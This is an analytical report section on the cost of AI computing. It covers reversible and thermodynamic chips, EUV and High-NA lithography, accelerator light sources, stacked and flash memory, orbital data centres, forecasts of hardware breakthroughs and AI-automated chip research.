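Reversible computing avoids a physical minimum on energy use by never erasing information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A Rubin site uses about 1.4 × 10^−13 joules for an 8-bit operation, roughly 50 million times as much, although each operation involves thousands of transistors. A reversible circuit can also recover most of the charge it uses if it switches slowly enough.

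Reversible chips are expensive because they run slowly. A circuit running at a tenth of the speed needs ten times as much silicon to do the same work, in return for saving at most 15% of the yearly cost. Reversible chips could still make sense where power is very scarce or silicon very cheap. Vaire Computing, a British startup, has made test chips but no AI processor that could replace a GPU.

Thermodynamic computing uses the electrical noise that ordinary chips suppress. At very low voltages, transistors behave partly at random, and a chip can use this to draw random samples using little energy. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes small transformer-like models adapted to the company's Z1 chip, in which each random bit connects to 16 others. The software averages many samples to produce ordinary numbers. Extropic claims that these models are over 100 times as energy-efficient as they would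 be on GPUs, but its design divides the work between the Z1 and a conventional processor. Buyers must still pay for conventional chips, and only the work that moves to the Z1 becomes more efficient. The models are also far smaller than the ones that fill data centres, and Extropic has yet to show the same gain at that size.

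## New ways of making chips and housing them

AI computing can also get cheaper without a new kind of processor, if existing kinds become cheaper to make or can be run somewhere cheaper. The most ambitious proposals are to print circuits with light from particle accelerators and to put data centres in orbit.

### How lithography affects the price of a wafer

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, and other machines etch the pattern or fill it with metal. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells scanners that use it.

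The narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is about

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor of about 0.33 in the best factories. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and standard scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit in a single exposure is about 13 nanometres. To print finer patterns, a factory splits them across several exposures, each with its own mask (the template for the pattern).

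A scanner's cost per wafer depends on how many wafers it prints in its lifetime. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* estimates that a $225 million EUV scanner can produce finished wafers worth more than $650 million a year. At a 10% cost of capital, the scanner costs $59 million a year if it lasts five years and $37 million if it lasts ten. That is 6% to 9% of the wafers' value, excluding upkeep, masks and chemicals.

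According to the American Physical Society's *2024 Newsletter* (2024), finer features need more light per unit of area, so a scanner prints fewer wafers per hour unless its light source also gets brighter.

### High-NA scanners

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55, which brings the limit down to about 8 nanometres. They cost around $380 million each, compared with $235 million for a current standard model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CFO confirms that 14A will be more expensive to use*. They also expose only 429 square millimetres at a time, half the usual area of 858, so a B200 die of about 800 would no longer fit. Designers of AI chips would have to use smaller dies or join two exposures almost perfectly.

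Futurum Group's *Will Intel Foundry's High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* puts the cost of a High-NA exposure at roughly 2.5 times that of a standard one, so High-NA saves money on exposures when it replaces three standard ones, but not two. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* reports a similar threshold from SemiAnalysis, which models High-NA becoming the cheaper choice for most layers around 2030.

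Intel is the first company to use High-NA EUV machines in volume. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was printing some layers of its Panther Lake PC processors with High-NA, at yields matching those of the standard scanners. Intel can print these layers on either type of machine, so the matching yields show that High-NA works but not that it saves money.

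TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, is holding off on High-NA. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive there, considers it too expensive for the expected benefit, according to SemiWiki. More Than Moore reports that TSMC is skipping it for its 2nm and A16 processes and has made no firm commitment to it through 2029. AI chips are therefore unlikely to depend on High-NA before about 2030, and even then it would mainly let transistors keep shrinking. Intel's finance chief has confirmed that 14A, the process Intel is planning around High-NA, will cost more to use than the current 18A.

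### Light from particle accelerators

ASML's scanners make EUV light by firing lasers at tiny drops of tin. The American startup xLight wants to replace this with a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets that make them swerve and give off EUV light. One laser would supply twenty or more scanners (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*).

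Doubling the light halves the exposure time, but the scanner takes just as long to move and align each wafer. If exposure takes two-thirds of a scanner's time, doubling the light raises its output by half and lowers its cost per wafer by a third.

xLight's *Building The World’s Most Powerful Lasers* advertises a 50% cut in the cost of EUV and a 20% cut in the total. Those figures fit together only if EUV makes up 40% of the total. If a wafer costs TSMC 40% of its selling price to make, the scanners account for only 14% to 23% of that production cost, so the rest would have to come from other EUV expenses. Even if a wafer did become 20% cheaper, a B200 would cost only about 3.5% less to make.

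xLight aims to have a prototype running wafers on an ASML scanner by 2028. The US government has finalised a $150 million award for it, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*. But a fault in a shared laser could stop twenty scanners at once, so factories will want long trials or a spare. ASML is also planning to raise its own sources to more than 1,000 watts, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*, which would give customers some of the same benefit without rebuilding their factories. Large-scale use before the early 2030s seems unlikely, especially since EUV itself arrived about nine years late.

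Substrate, another American startup, wants to replace EUV. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, whose shorter wavelength could let them print patterns in one exposure that require several with EUV. It also plans to run its own factories and cut the price of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025).

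The $100,000 wafer price is Substrate's own forecast for 2030. Today's most advanced wafers cost about $30,000, according to PhoneArena, so Substrate's target is about a third of the current price. Most of that saving would have to come from outside lithography. If EUV scanners account for 6% to 9% of a wafer's price, getting them free would cut the price by at most 9%. Substrate could accept a lower profit than TSMC, but it would still have to buy the etching, deposition and testing equipment that fills the rest of a factory.

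The $100 million that Substrate announced in October 2025 is less than half the price of one standard EUV scanner, and a leading factory costs about $25 billion. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was struck that a company with no product for sale had received so much press coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* describes a report by Fox Chapel Research that questions both the technology and the founders' record. A forecast to 2030 should give Substrate almost no weight, because printing fine lines in a laboratory falls far short of making billions of working transistors.

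### What half-price wafers would save

Logic dies make up only about 14% of a B200's production cost. Halving the price of wafers would save about $550 per chip, counting the dies lost in packaging, which is 9% of the production cost but only 1.6% of a $35,000 selling price. Accelerators account for about 44% of a site's yearly cost, so the site's yearly cost would fall by 0.7% if Nvidia lowered its price by $550, or by about 4% if it lowered its price enough to keep the same percentage margin.

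Designers could instead spend the money on more silicon. Suppose that a B200 had four logic dies instead of two and that packaging cost twice as much, but the memory stayed the same. With half-price wafers, the chip would cost about 17% more to make and have twice the arithmetic speed, which is 71% more speed per dollar of production cost. The same change at today's wafer price would bring a gain of 48%, so cheaper wafers would raise the larger chip's speed per dollar by only about 15%. Power and memory have probably done more than wafer prices to keep Nvidia from doubling the silicon.

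The extra silicon could hold memory instead. If wafers cost half as much, the on-chip memory in a Cerebras processor would cost about $195 per gigabyte, still almost four times the $53 that Bernstein expects for high-bandwidth memory in 2027.

Wafers would matter much more if they were scarce. At Epoch AI's yields, a $17,000 wafer provides enough dies for about 16 B200s, which together sell for around $550,000. If wafers were the only thing limiting production, Nvidia would gain far more from one extra wafer than from a discount on the wafers it already had. Wafers aren't the main limit at present, since the four largest AI chip companies used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025. But if their use doubled every year and supply stayed the same, they would need nearly all of it by 2028. A light source that let existing scanners print more wafers could then lower chip prices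 by easing the shortage, even if each wafer cost as much as before.

### Stacking memory on the processor

Stacking high-bandwidth memory on top of the processor instead of beside it allows far more connections between the two. The number that fit in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their spacing, so reducing the spacing from 36 micrometres to 9 makes room for 16 times as many. The connections are also shorter, which saves energy.

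AMD has sold a partial version since 2023. Its MI300X accelerator stacks computing dies on top of dies that hold cache, a small and fast kind of memory, but its main memory still sits beside them. Moving that memory onto the processor is harder because DRAM loses its contents faster as it warms up, and memory on top of a GPU would also block heat from reaching the cooling plate.

A stack works only if every layer and joint in it works. If each layer and its joint work with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability y^n. With 12 layers, a 99% success rate per layer means 89% of stacks work, while a 97% rate means 69% do. Adding an expensive GPU to the stack raises the cost of every failure.

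Stacking a processor's main memory on top of it could let the chip do more work per dollar, though it would not make memory cheaper per gigabyte. If a stacked chip cost 30% more and read its memory twice as fast, each dollar would buy 54% more of the work limited by memory speed, such as generating text one token at a time. Companies settle a chip's design years before they sell it, so these chips are unlikely to fill many data centres before about 2030.

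### Cheaper kinds of memory

A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to the memory maker Micron. The same factory can therefore make more memory for accelerators that can use ordinary types. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, an AI card with 768 GB of LPDDR, the memory used in phones. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced Rubin CPX, a chip with 128 GB of graphics memory. It is designed for prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, which depends less on fast memory.

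These substitutes offer less protection from a shortage than their low cost suggests. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, and when they move factory space to high-bandwidth memory, which is more profitable, ordinary DRAM becomes expensive too.

High-bandwidth flash is a more radical substitute for high-bandwidth memory. SanDisk, which is developing it with SK Hynix, stacks flash memory in much the same way and claims 8 to 16 times the capacity at a similar cost and reading speed. In 2025, it planned to have samples in the second half of 2026 and the first AI devices using the memory in early 2027. Flash is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing, so it is unsuitable for the data a chip stores about each conversation, but it suits a model's weights, which the chip reads constantly and seldom changes.

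At Bernstein's 2027 prices, high-bandwidth memory makes up about 12% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. If flash replaced half of it at a tenth of the price per gigabyte, the rack would cost about 5% less. The effect on supply could be larger, because high-bandwidth memory limits production and each accelerator would need half as much of it. If the first devices work, large-scale use could begin around 2028 or 2029, earlier than for any other technology in this section that is still in development.

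### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites to avoid the shortage of power on the ground. Google's proposal, Project Suncatcher, uses an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A solar panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitude on Earth, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). A satellite also avoids the long wait for a grid connection.

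But a rocket has to carry everything into orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google compare the launch cost with a data centre's electricity costs. Their best example is SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, a communications satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and produces an estimated 28 kilowatts. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs about $4,100 per kilowatt, or roughly $810 per kilowatt for each of its five years in service. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt. The researchers therefore treat $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch costs become comparable to energy costs.

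Harper points out in *The $200/kg Threshold* that Google doesn't claim a data centre in space would beat one on Earth at that price. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the cost of capital, which at 10% raises the $810 to about $1,100. Electricity at Epoch AI's model site costs only about $600 a year per kilowatt of IT power, so launch would have to cost about $110 per kilogram to match it.

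An orbital data centre would also replace the building and its power and cooling equipment, which cost another $1,600 a year per kilowatt. Together with electricity, that makes $2,200 out of the ground site's $8,500. The table shows how much of this launch would use up, assuming the Starlink satellite's weight per kilowatt, a five-year life and a 10% cost of capital:

| Launch price per kilogram | Basis | Yearly launch cost per kilowatt |
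| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,600 | Falcon 9, price used in Google's analysis | $19,500 |
| $1,500 | Falcon Heavy | $8,100 |
| $1,000 | ARK Invest's estimate of SpaceX's cost | $5,400 |
| $300 | Google's slower projection for the mid-2030s | $1,600 |
| $200 | Google's main projection for about 2035 | $1,100 |
| $60 | Google's estimate of SpaceX's own cost if it uses each Starship part ten times | $330 |

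Semafor's *Google wants to build solar-powered data centers in space* gives the Falcon Heavy price, and *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports ARK's estimate. At the Falcon 9 price, launch alone costs more than twice as much as running the whole ground site, including its chips.

At about $400 per kilogram, launch alone would use up the full $2,200. At $200, about $1,100 a year would be left to pay for the solar panels, radiators, thrusters and links between satellites. Over five years, that covers a purchase price of about $4,200 per kilowatt, or less than $120,000 for a satellite the size of the Starlink. A building on the ground costs $12,000 per kilowatt but lasts about twenty years, while the satellite's power and cooling equipment is lost when its chips wear out.

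Google forecasts launch prices with a learning curve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. When Falcon Heavy arrived, the price was $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes. On this curve, the price reaches $200 after almost ten doublings, at about 370,000 tonnes. Launching that much would take roughly 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or 180 a year for ten years.

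The result is very sensitive to the learning rate, which the researchers put between 18% and 24% depending on the data they used. The required tonnage is about 100,000 tonnes at 24%, but about 860,000 at 18%. SpaceX's price has also fallen in large steps when new rockets arrived, so a lot depends on whether Starship flies often and cheaply.

### Heat, radiation and repairs

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate it. Each square metre of surface gives off

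ε × σ × T⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 60°C, a panel radiating from both sides gives off about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, before subtracting heat from the Sun and the Earth. A gigawatt would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators and 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels. The sizes are physically possible, but every square metre adds weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save weight by combining all three functions in the same panels.

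Radiation looks less serious for running models than for training them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's v6e TPU in a proton beam. Its memory first behaved irregularly at almost three times the dose expected over five years, and the accumulated radiation caused no permanent damage even at twenty times the five-year dose. At the expected yearly dose, each chip would make about nine undetected errors a year. That hardly matters when running a model if each error spoils only one answer. But a training run on 100,000 chips would have about 100 such errors an hour, and the researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

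In orbit, broken chips could cost more than the free sunlight saves. A technician can replace a failed chip on the ground, but the owner of an orbital data centre must launch spares or accept the loss. If 5% of chips failed each year and were not replaced, an average of 12% would be out of use over five years. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of servers and networks at $6.2 billion per gigawatt, so these failures would waste about $0.7 billion a year, slightly more than the ground site's whole electricity bill. BCG (2026) identifies cooling and maintenance as the main bottlenecks and considers launch closer to being ready.

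Google's staff disagree about the outlook for data centres in orbit. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in November 2025 that orbit would be a more normal place to build them in "a decade or so", according to Quartz (2026). A year later, Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs energy for Google's data centres, said they could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. Launch at the Falcon 9 price would make a data centre only about three times as expensive, so most of a hundredfold difference would have to come from other costs, perhaps from building satellites in small numbers.

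### What companies have flown and filed

Starcloud, a startup, launched its first satellite in November 2025 to test AI models on an Nvidia processor, according to ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four TPUs on 1 October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Google runs the chips for 15 minutes at a time, then turns them off so they can cool. The tests should last about a year.

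SpaceX has filed the largest plan, for up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind, which the US Federal Communications Commission authorised in November 2026. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must start by November 2033 and deploy a tenth of the satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March to launch 51,600.

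The deadlines allow a much slower pace than Elon Musk predicted in January 2026, when he said space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years. If SpaceX's satellites each produced 28 kilowatts, the 100,000 due by 2035 would provide 2.8 gigawatts, slightly less than SpaceX is building on the ground. Its AI satellites may be much more powerful, but they would need larger panels and radiators.

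Large-scale use of orbital data centres before the mid-2030s would require launch prices to fall much faster than Google projects. At the Starlink satellite's weight per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh about 20,000 tonnes and take roughly 100 Starship flights. The owner would avoid an electricity bill, which is about 7% of a ground site's yearly cost. A company that can't get a grid connection at any price has a stronger reason to consider orbit, but for now it can buy gas turbines or fuel cells for far less than a launch costs.

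## Estimating the chance that a breakthrough changes the forecast

Forecasters who doubt that orbital data centres or hard-wired chips will matter by 2030 still need to estimate the chance that they will. They can use earlier hardware breakthroughs as a guide to how long new technology takes to reach buyers and how much it saves. But the past cost trend already includes some of the savings from those breakthroughs, so a forecast that extends the trend and then adds savings from new ones could count some savings twice.

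### Six earlier breakthroughs

| Technology | Early demonstration | Outcome | Years to volume use | Effect on the cost of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics chips for neural networks | 2004 | Standard in AI research soon after 2012 | About 8 | Large one-time fall |
| Low-precision arithmetic and tensor cores | 2014 | In Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2017 | About 3 | Roughly tenfold more 16-bit speed |
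| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1986 | In chip factories from about 2019 | About 33 | Transistors kept shrinking, but wafers got dearer |
| IBM's Josephson-junction computer | Mid-1960s | Cancelled in 1983 | Never | None |
| 450 mm wafers | 2008 (industry plan) | Abandoned by 2017 | Never | None |
| 3D XPoint memory | 2015 | On sale from 2017, discontinued in 2022 | Never | None that lasted |

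In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network about 20 times as fast on a graphics card as on an ordinary processor. Programmers then had to disguise such calculations as graphics. Nvidia's CUDA software removed that obstacle in 2007, and most AI researchers switched after 2012, when a network trained on two gaming cards won a major image-recognition contest. Estimates of the saving differ a lot. Intel engineers calculated in 2010 that, with well-tuned software on both sides, a graphics card was only 2.5 times as fast on average. (Intel sold the processors that the cards were replacing.)

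Low-precision arithmetic spread fastest because it needed no new factory. Researchers showed in 2014 and 2015 that neural networks can work with numbers stored in fewer bits, and Nvidia could add suitable circuits to its next design. According to Epoch AI, the speed-ups from these shorter formats are equivalent to three to nine years of ordinary progress in 32-bit speed.

EUV took about 33 years to reach factories, largely because nobody could make a bright enough light source. It let factories keep printing finer patterns without adding more and more exposures per layer, but it did not make a finished wafer cheaper than the previous generation's.

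IBM spent more than fifteen years on a computer made of Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work near absolute zero. The company had trouble with the memory chips, and silicon improved so much in the meantime that the remaining advantage no longer justified the expense. 3D XPoint, a memory from Intel and Micron, did reach the market, two years after the companies announced it as up to 1,000 times faster than flash. But sales stayed too small to bring its cost down while flash and ordinary memory kept getting cheaper. Intel wrote off $559 million of unsold inventory when it abandoned the product.

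Both technologies lost to ordinary chips, which kept improving. If ordinary chips improve by 38% a year, a new chip with a fivefold advantage today would lose all of it if delayed by five years.

The plan for 450 mm wafers failed for a different reason. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to aim for pilot production in 2012, since each wafer would have 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. But a scanner exposes a wafer patch by patch, so a larger wafer saves little on lithography, and equipment makers would have had to redesign their machines for a few customers. ASML suspended its work on 450 mm machines in 2013.

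Three successes out of six overstates the next candidate's chances, because people remember the successes and a few spectacular failures but forget the many projects that ended quietly. A list written in advance gives a fairer count. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap named several possible successors to conventional lithography, including EUV, electron-beam projection and ion-beam projection. Only EUV reached volume production. The method chipmakers used until EUV was ready, which puts water under the lens, was added to the roadmap later.

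Hindsight affects the dates too, because once a technology has succeeded, historians look for its earliest demonstration. Counting from CUDA instead of the 2004 experiment cuts the delay for graphics chips from eight years to five.

### Did they bend the trend or sustain it?

The 18-year trend for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 38% a year after inflation, includes the tenfold gain from tensor cores and direct 16-bit arithmetic. If that gain is spread evenly over the 18 years, it contributes a factor of 10^(5/18), or 1.9, to a five-year forecast and 3.6 to a ten-year one. The baseline forecast of a fivefold gain by 2030 therefore already assumes substantial further invention. A forecaster who expects a new chip to bring a fourfold gain by 2035, and multiplies the trend by four, counts nearly all of that gain twice.

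The history of ordinary processors supports this argument. Growth in 32-bit computing per dollar eventually slowed sharply after chip designers could no longer lower the voltage and found no equally good substitute. Steady progress had depended on a supply of new ideas. The old trend also includes the use of computers to design computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives better chips powering better design tools as an example of an earlier feedback loop.

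However, extending a past trend can miss the gain from a breakthrough. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years for nearly two decades, with no obvious change when tensor cores arrived. Switching to 16-bit tensor cores gave a further eightfold gain on average, equal to about seven years of that trend. A forecast made in 2015 by extending the 32-bit trend would have missed it.

A record of GPU prices also can't include a switch to or from GPUs. The move from ordinary processors to GPUs made AI much cheaper, but the 38% figure doesn't include that gain. Replacing GPUs with a new kind of processor would be a similar change.

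The record is also too short to show how often large jumps occur. If they occur at random, a single jump in 18 years is consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every four years to one every 350 years (a 90% interval).

A forecaster can decide how to treat a possible breakthrough by checking whether the historical record includes anything similar. The record includes new kinds of memory, better packaging and shorter number formats, so the forecaster should normally assume that the trend already accounts for further progress of those kinds. The replacement of GPUs and chip research done mostly by AI have no precedent in the record, so the forecaster should estimate their probabilities separately.

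### From a demonstration to a lower price

The chance that a breakthrough changes the forecast is easier to estimate in steps. The example here is a hypothetical processor that would give buyers ten times as much computing per dollar. Tensor cores increased speed by about the same factor. The percentages below are illustrative judgements, and the dates are counted from the end of 2026.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance if earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far | Likely date |
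| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | It runs a current, full-size model accurately | 50% | 50% | End of 2027 |
| Manufacturable product | A factory makes thousands with good yields | 40% | 20% | End of 2029 |
| Software support | Customers can move their models without long rewrites | 70% | 14% | End of 2030 |
| Factory capacity | Supply is large enough to affect the whole market | 70% | 10% | End of 2032 |
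| Price passed on | Buyers receive the saving, and the seller doesn't keep it as margin | 60% | 6% | End of 2033 |

IBM's superconducting computer failed at the second step. Graphics chips went three years without good software, and 3D XPoint never reached the volume it needed. The last step can also fail, because a seller with a tenfold advantage and little competition has no reason to cut its price tenfold.

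Each percentage must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A processor that a factory already makes by the thousand probably has rich backers and committed customers, so it is more likely to pass the later steps than a typical laboratory project is. Ignoring this and putting 40% on every step would give 1% instead of 6%. Splitting the path into more steps also makes the estimate too low, because each new step seems to need another discount.

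The steps add up to seven years, but that total is uncertain. Suppose it has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 4.7 and 10.4 years, and its logarithm is normally distributed. A successful candidate then has an 8% chance of finishing by the end of 2030 and a 73% chance by the end of 2035. Multiplying these chances by the 6% gives roughly 0.5% and 4%.

But there are many candidates, and with ten independent ones of this quality, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% by 2030 and 36% by 2035. They aren't really independent, since a memory shortage or customers' attachment to Nvidia's software could stop several at once, so 30% is more reasonable for 2035.

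The historical record of one tenfold jump in 18 years roughly implies a 39% chance of another by the end of 2035, which is close to the estimate above, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. The lower estimate of 5% for 2030 is reasonable because a processor that will fill data centres within four years should already be close to mass production, and no processor with a proven tenfold advantage is at that stage.

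### Combining the breakthrough with the baseline

The baseline and the breakthrough are two possible futures, so their probability distributions have to be mixed. If F(x) is the baseline probability that the gain is at most x, and p is the chance of a tenfold breakthrough, then

probability that the gain is at most x = (1 − p) × F(x) + p × F(x/10)

For 2030, the baseline has a median gain of 5.0-fold since the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.2 to 21. Extending the same formula to 2035 gives a median of 25-fold and a range from 2.6 to 240. The table adds the breakthrough in three ways, with p at 5% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. The upper figures are 95th percentiles.

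| Method | 2030 median | 2030 upper | 2035 median | 2035 upper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend alone | 5.0 | 21 | 25 | 240 |
| Trend plus the full tenfold gain | 5.3 | 32 | 45 | 990 |
| Trend plus only the excess over past jumps | 5.3 | 26 | 34 | 380 |
| Trend without past jumps, plus the full tenfold gain | 2.8 | 17 | 13 | 280 |

Adding a 5% chance of a tenfold gain barely moves the 2030 median, but raises the upper end of the range by half. In the 2035 forecast both move, but the upper end moves much further than the median because the breakthrough probably still won't have arrived.

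The average is misleading here because a 30% chance of a tenfold gain multiplies the average outcome by 3.7 but the median by only 1.8. A company should use the median when deciding how many chips to order for a typical future, and the upper end of the forecast when judging whether its existing chips could lose their value.

The second row counts past jumps twice if the new processor is the kind of advance the trend already includes. The third row divides the tenfold gain by the 1.9 or 3.6 that such jumps contribute. This still slightly overstates the gain, because it doesn't lower the trend for cases where no breakthrough comes. The last row removes the old tenfold jump from the trend and adds the new one, so nothing is counted twice. But it assumes that the ten listed candidates are the only possible sources of large gains, and a list made in 2014 would probably have been incomplete.

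In both years, the plain trend's median lies between the medians in the last two rows. A sensible way to allow for ordinary breakthroughs is to keep the trend's median and raise only the upper end of the range, to around 26-fold for 2030 and 280- to 380-fold for 2035.

### Chip research done by AI

History could be most misleading as a guide if AI takes over the research, because human engineers developed all six technologies in the table, and their number grew slowly.

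AI already helps design chips. Google has used machine learning to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of its TPU, although some specialists dispute that this beats good conventional tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. It also sped up an important piece of the software used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. With AI's help, OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the usual time.

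If a chip takes one year to design instead of two, each idea reaches the market a year sooner, which gives a one-time gain of one year of progress. The trend becomes steeper only if good ideas also arrive faster.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could create a feedback loop in chip research. AI designs better chips, the chips run more and better AI, and that AI does more chip research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times chip technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

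If r is 4, for example, doubling the total research effort makes chips 16 times as good. If AI does all the research and its output rises in step with the chips, the next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work, but the work is done 16 times as fast, so it takes an eighth of the time. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

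*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from historical evidence that r was about 5 for all spending on hardware research. It assumes that thinking makes up 60% of that research, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips also allow more capable models, and reduces it to perhaps 4 to account for easy discoveries running out. After also allowing for physical limits, it puts the chance that the loop would accelerate at very roughly 65%.

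That figure assumes that AI has already automated all the thinking in chip research, so forecasters have to multiply it by the chance of full automation before the forecast date. It also leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. The researchers call their note rough, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments and equipment.

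Suppose instead that thinking takes up 60% of the time needed to develop a new generation, and that the other 40% goes on experiments that nobody can speed up. By the share-of-cost rule, even infinitely fast thinking would then make development only 2.5 times as fast.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for a chip factory, describes what those experiments involve. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change in one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. Leading-edge factories have needed one to two years of trial runs to get good yields. AI can speed up the analysis of each run but not the run itself. Assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a factory takes seven to nine months, and building a new factory takes two to four years.

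The engineer imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and guesses that it would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. After three years of 18.2% growth, factories would have only 11% more capacity than with 14% growth.

This reply is a stronger argument against expecting many more chips than against expecting better ones. The engineer sets aside progress in chip design, and existing factories can make better designs. Davidson and colleagues say that a factory can start making a new design within weeks. AI chip companies also use only a small share of the world's advanced logic capacity, so they have room to take more from makers of phones and PCs. They don't have the same room with memory, and a new memory process needs the slow trial runs that the engineer describes.

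Even an excellent new chip design takes time to affect the total supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If a factory switched to a better chip tomorrow, it would still need most of a year to produce as much capacity as is already installed, unless the new chip was several times as fast.

The loop could also become stronger without much progress in automating chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. In such a boom, chips could improve very fast while demand kept their rents high.

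Suppose, as a moderate scenario, that from the end of 2028 AI doubles the pace of improvement in chips sold, so that each year brings two years' worth of the 38% trend. Performance per dollar would then be 1.9 times the trend level by 2030 and 9.5 times by 2035. Giving this scenario a 30% chance raises the 2030 median from 5-fold to 6-fold. It raises the 2035 median from 25-fold to about 45-fold, and the upper end of the 2035 range from 240-fold to about 950-fold.

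Those 2035 figures are close to those in the table's second row, but they involve little double counting, because no past trend includes research done mostly by AI. The scenario may be hard to sustain until 2035, because it implies a gain of nearly 240-fold, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that the present kind of chip can improve only about 100-fold before it nears its physical limits. They put the limit for other kinds of chip at about a million-fold.

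AI-run research matters far more for the 2035 forecast than for the 2030 one, because most chips sold in 2030 will come from factories that companies have already built or started, and from manufacturing processes now in development. Faster research could still improve the chips' designs and software by 2030.

### Why a proof about multiplication need not save money

AI has also made discoveries about the arithmetic chips do that can sound like enormous savings. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The method taught in school uses n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent of n is 2.25. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion.

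The exponent describes only how the work grows as the grids get larger, so the thousandfold difference does not mean a thousandfold speed-up. A method that needs c × n^2.25 operations needs fewer than the school method only if n is larger than c^(4/3). In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit method whose exponent comes as close to 2.25 as desired, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If c were a million, the method would need fewer operations only for grids more than 100 million numbers wide. At one byte per number, one grid of that size would fill the high-bandwidth memory of about 480 Vera Rubin racks.

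OpenAI showed in October that an exponent of 2.25 was achievable, and the November proof rules out anything lower. Maier (2026) concludes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof would not change practical computing. It still leaves plenty of room for better methods, since the proven minimum for grids 10,000 wide is only half a billion multiplications.

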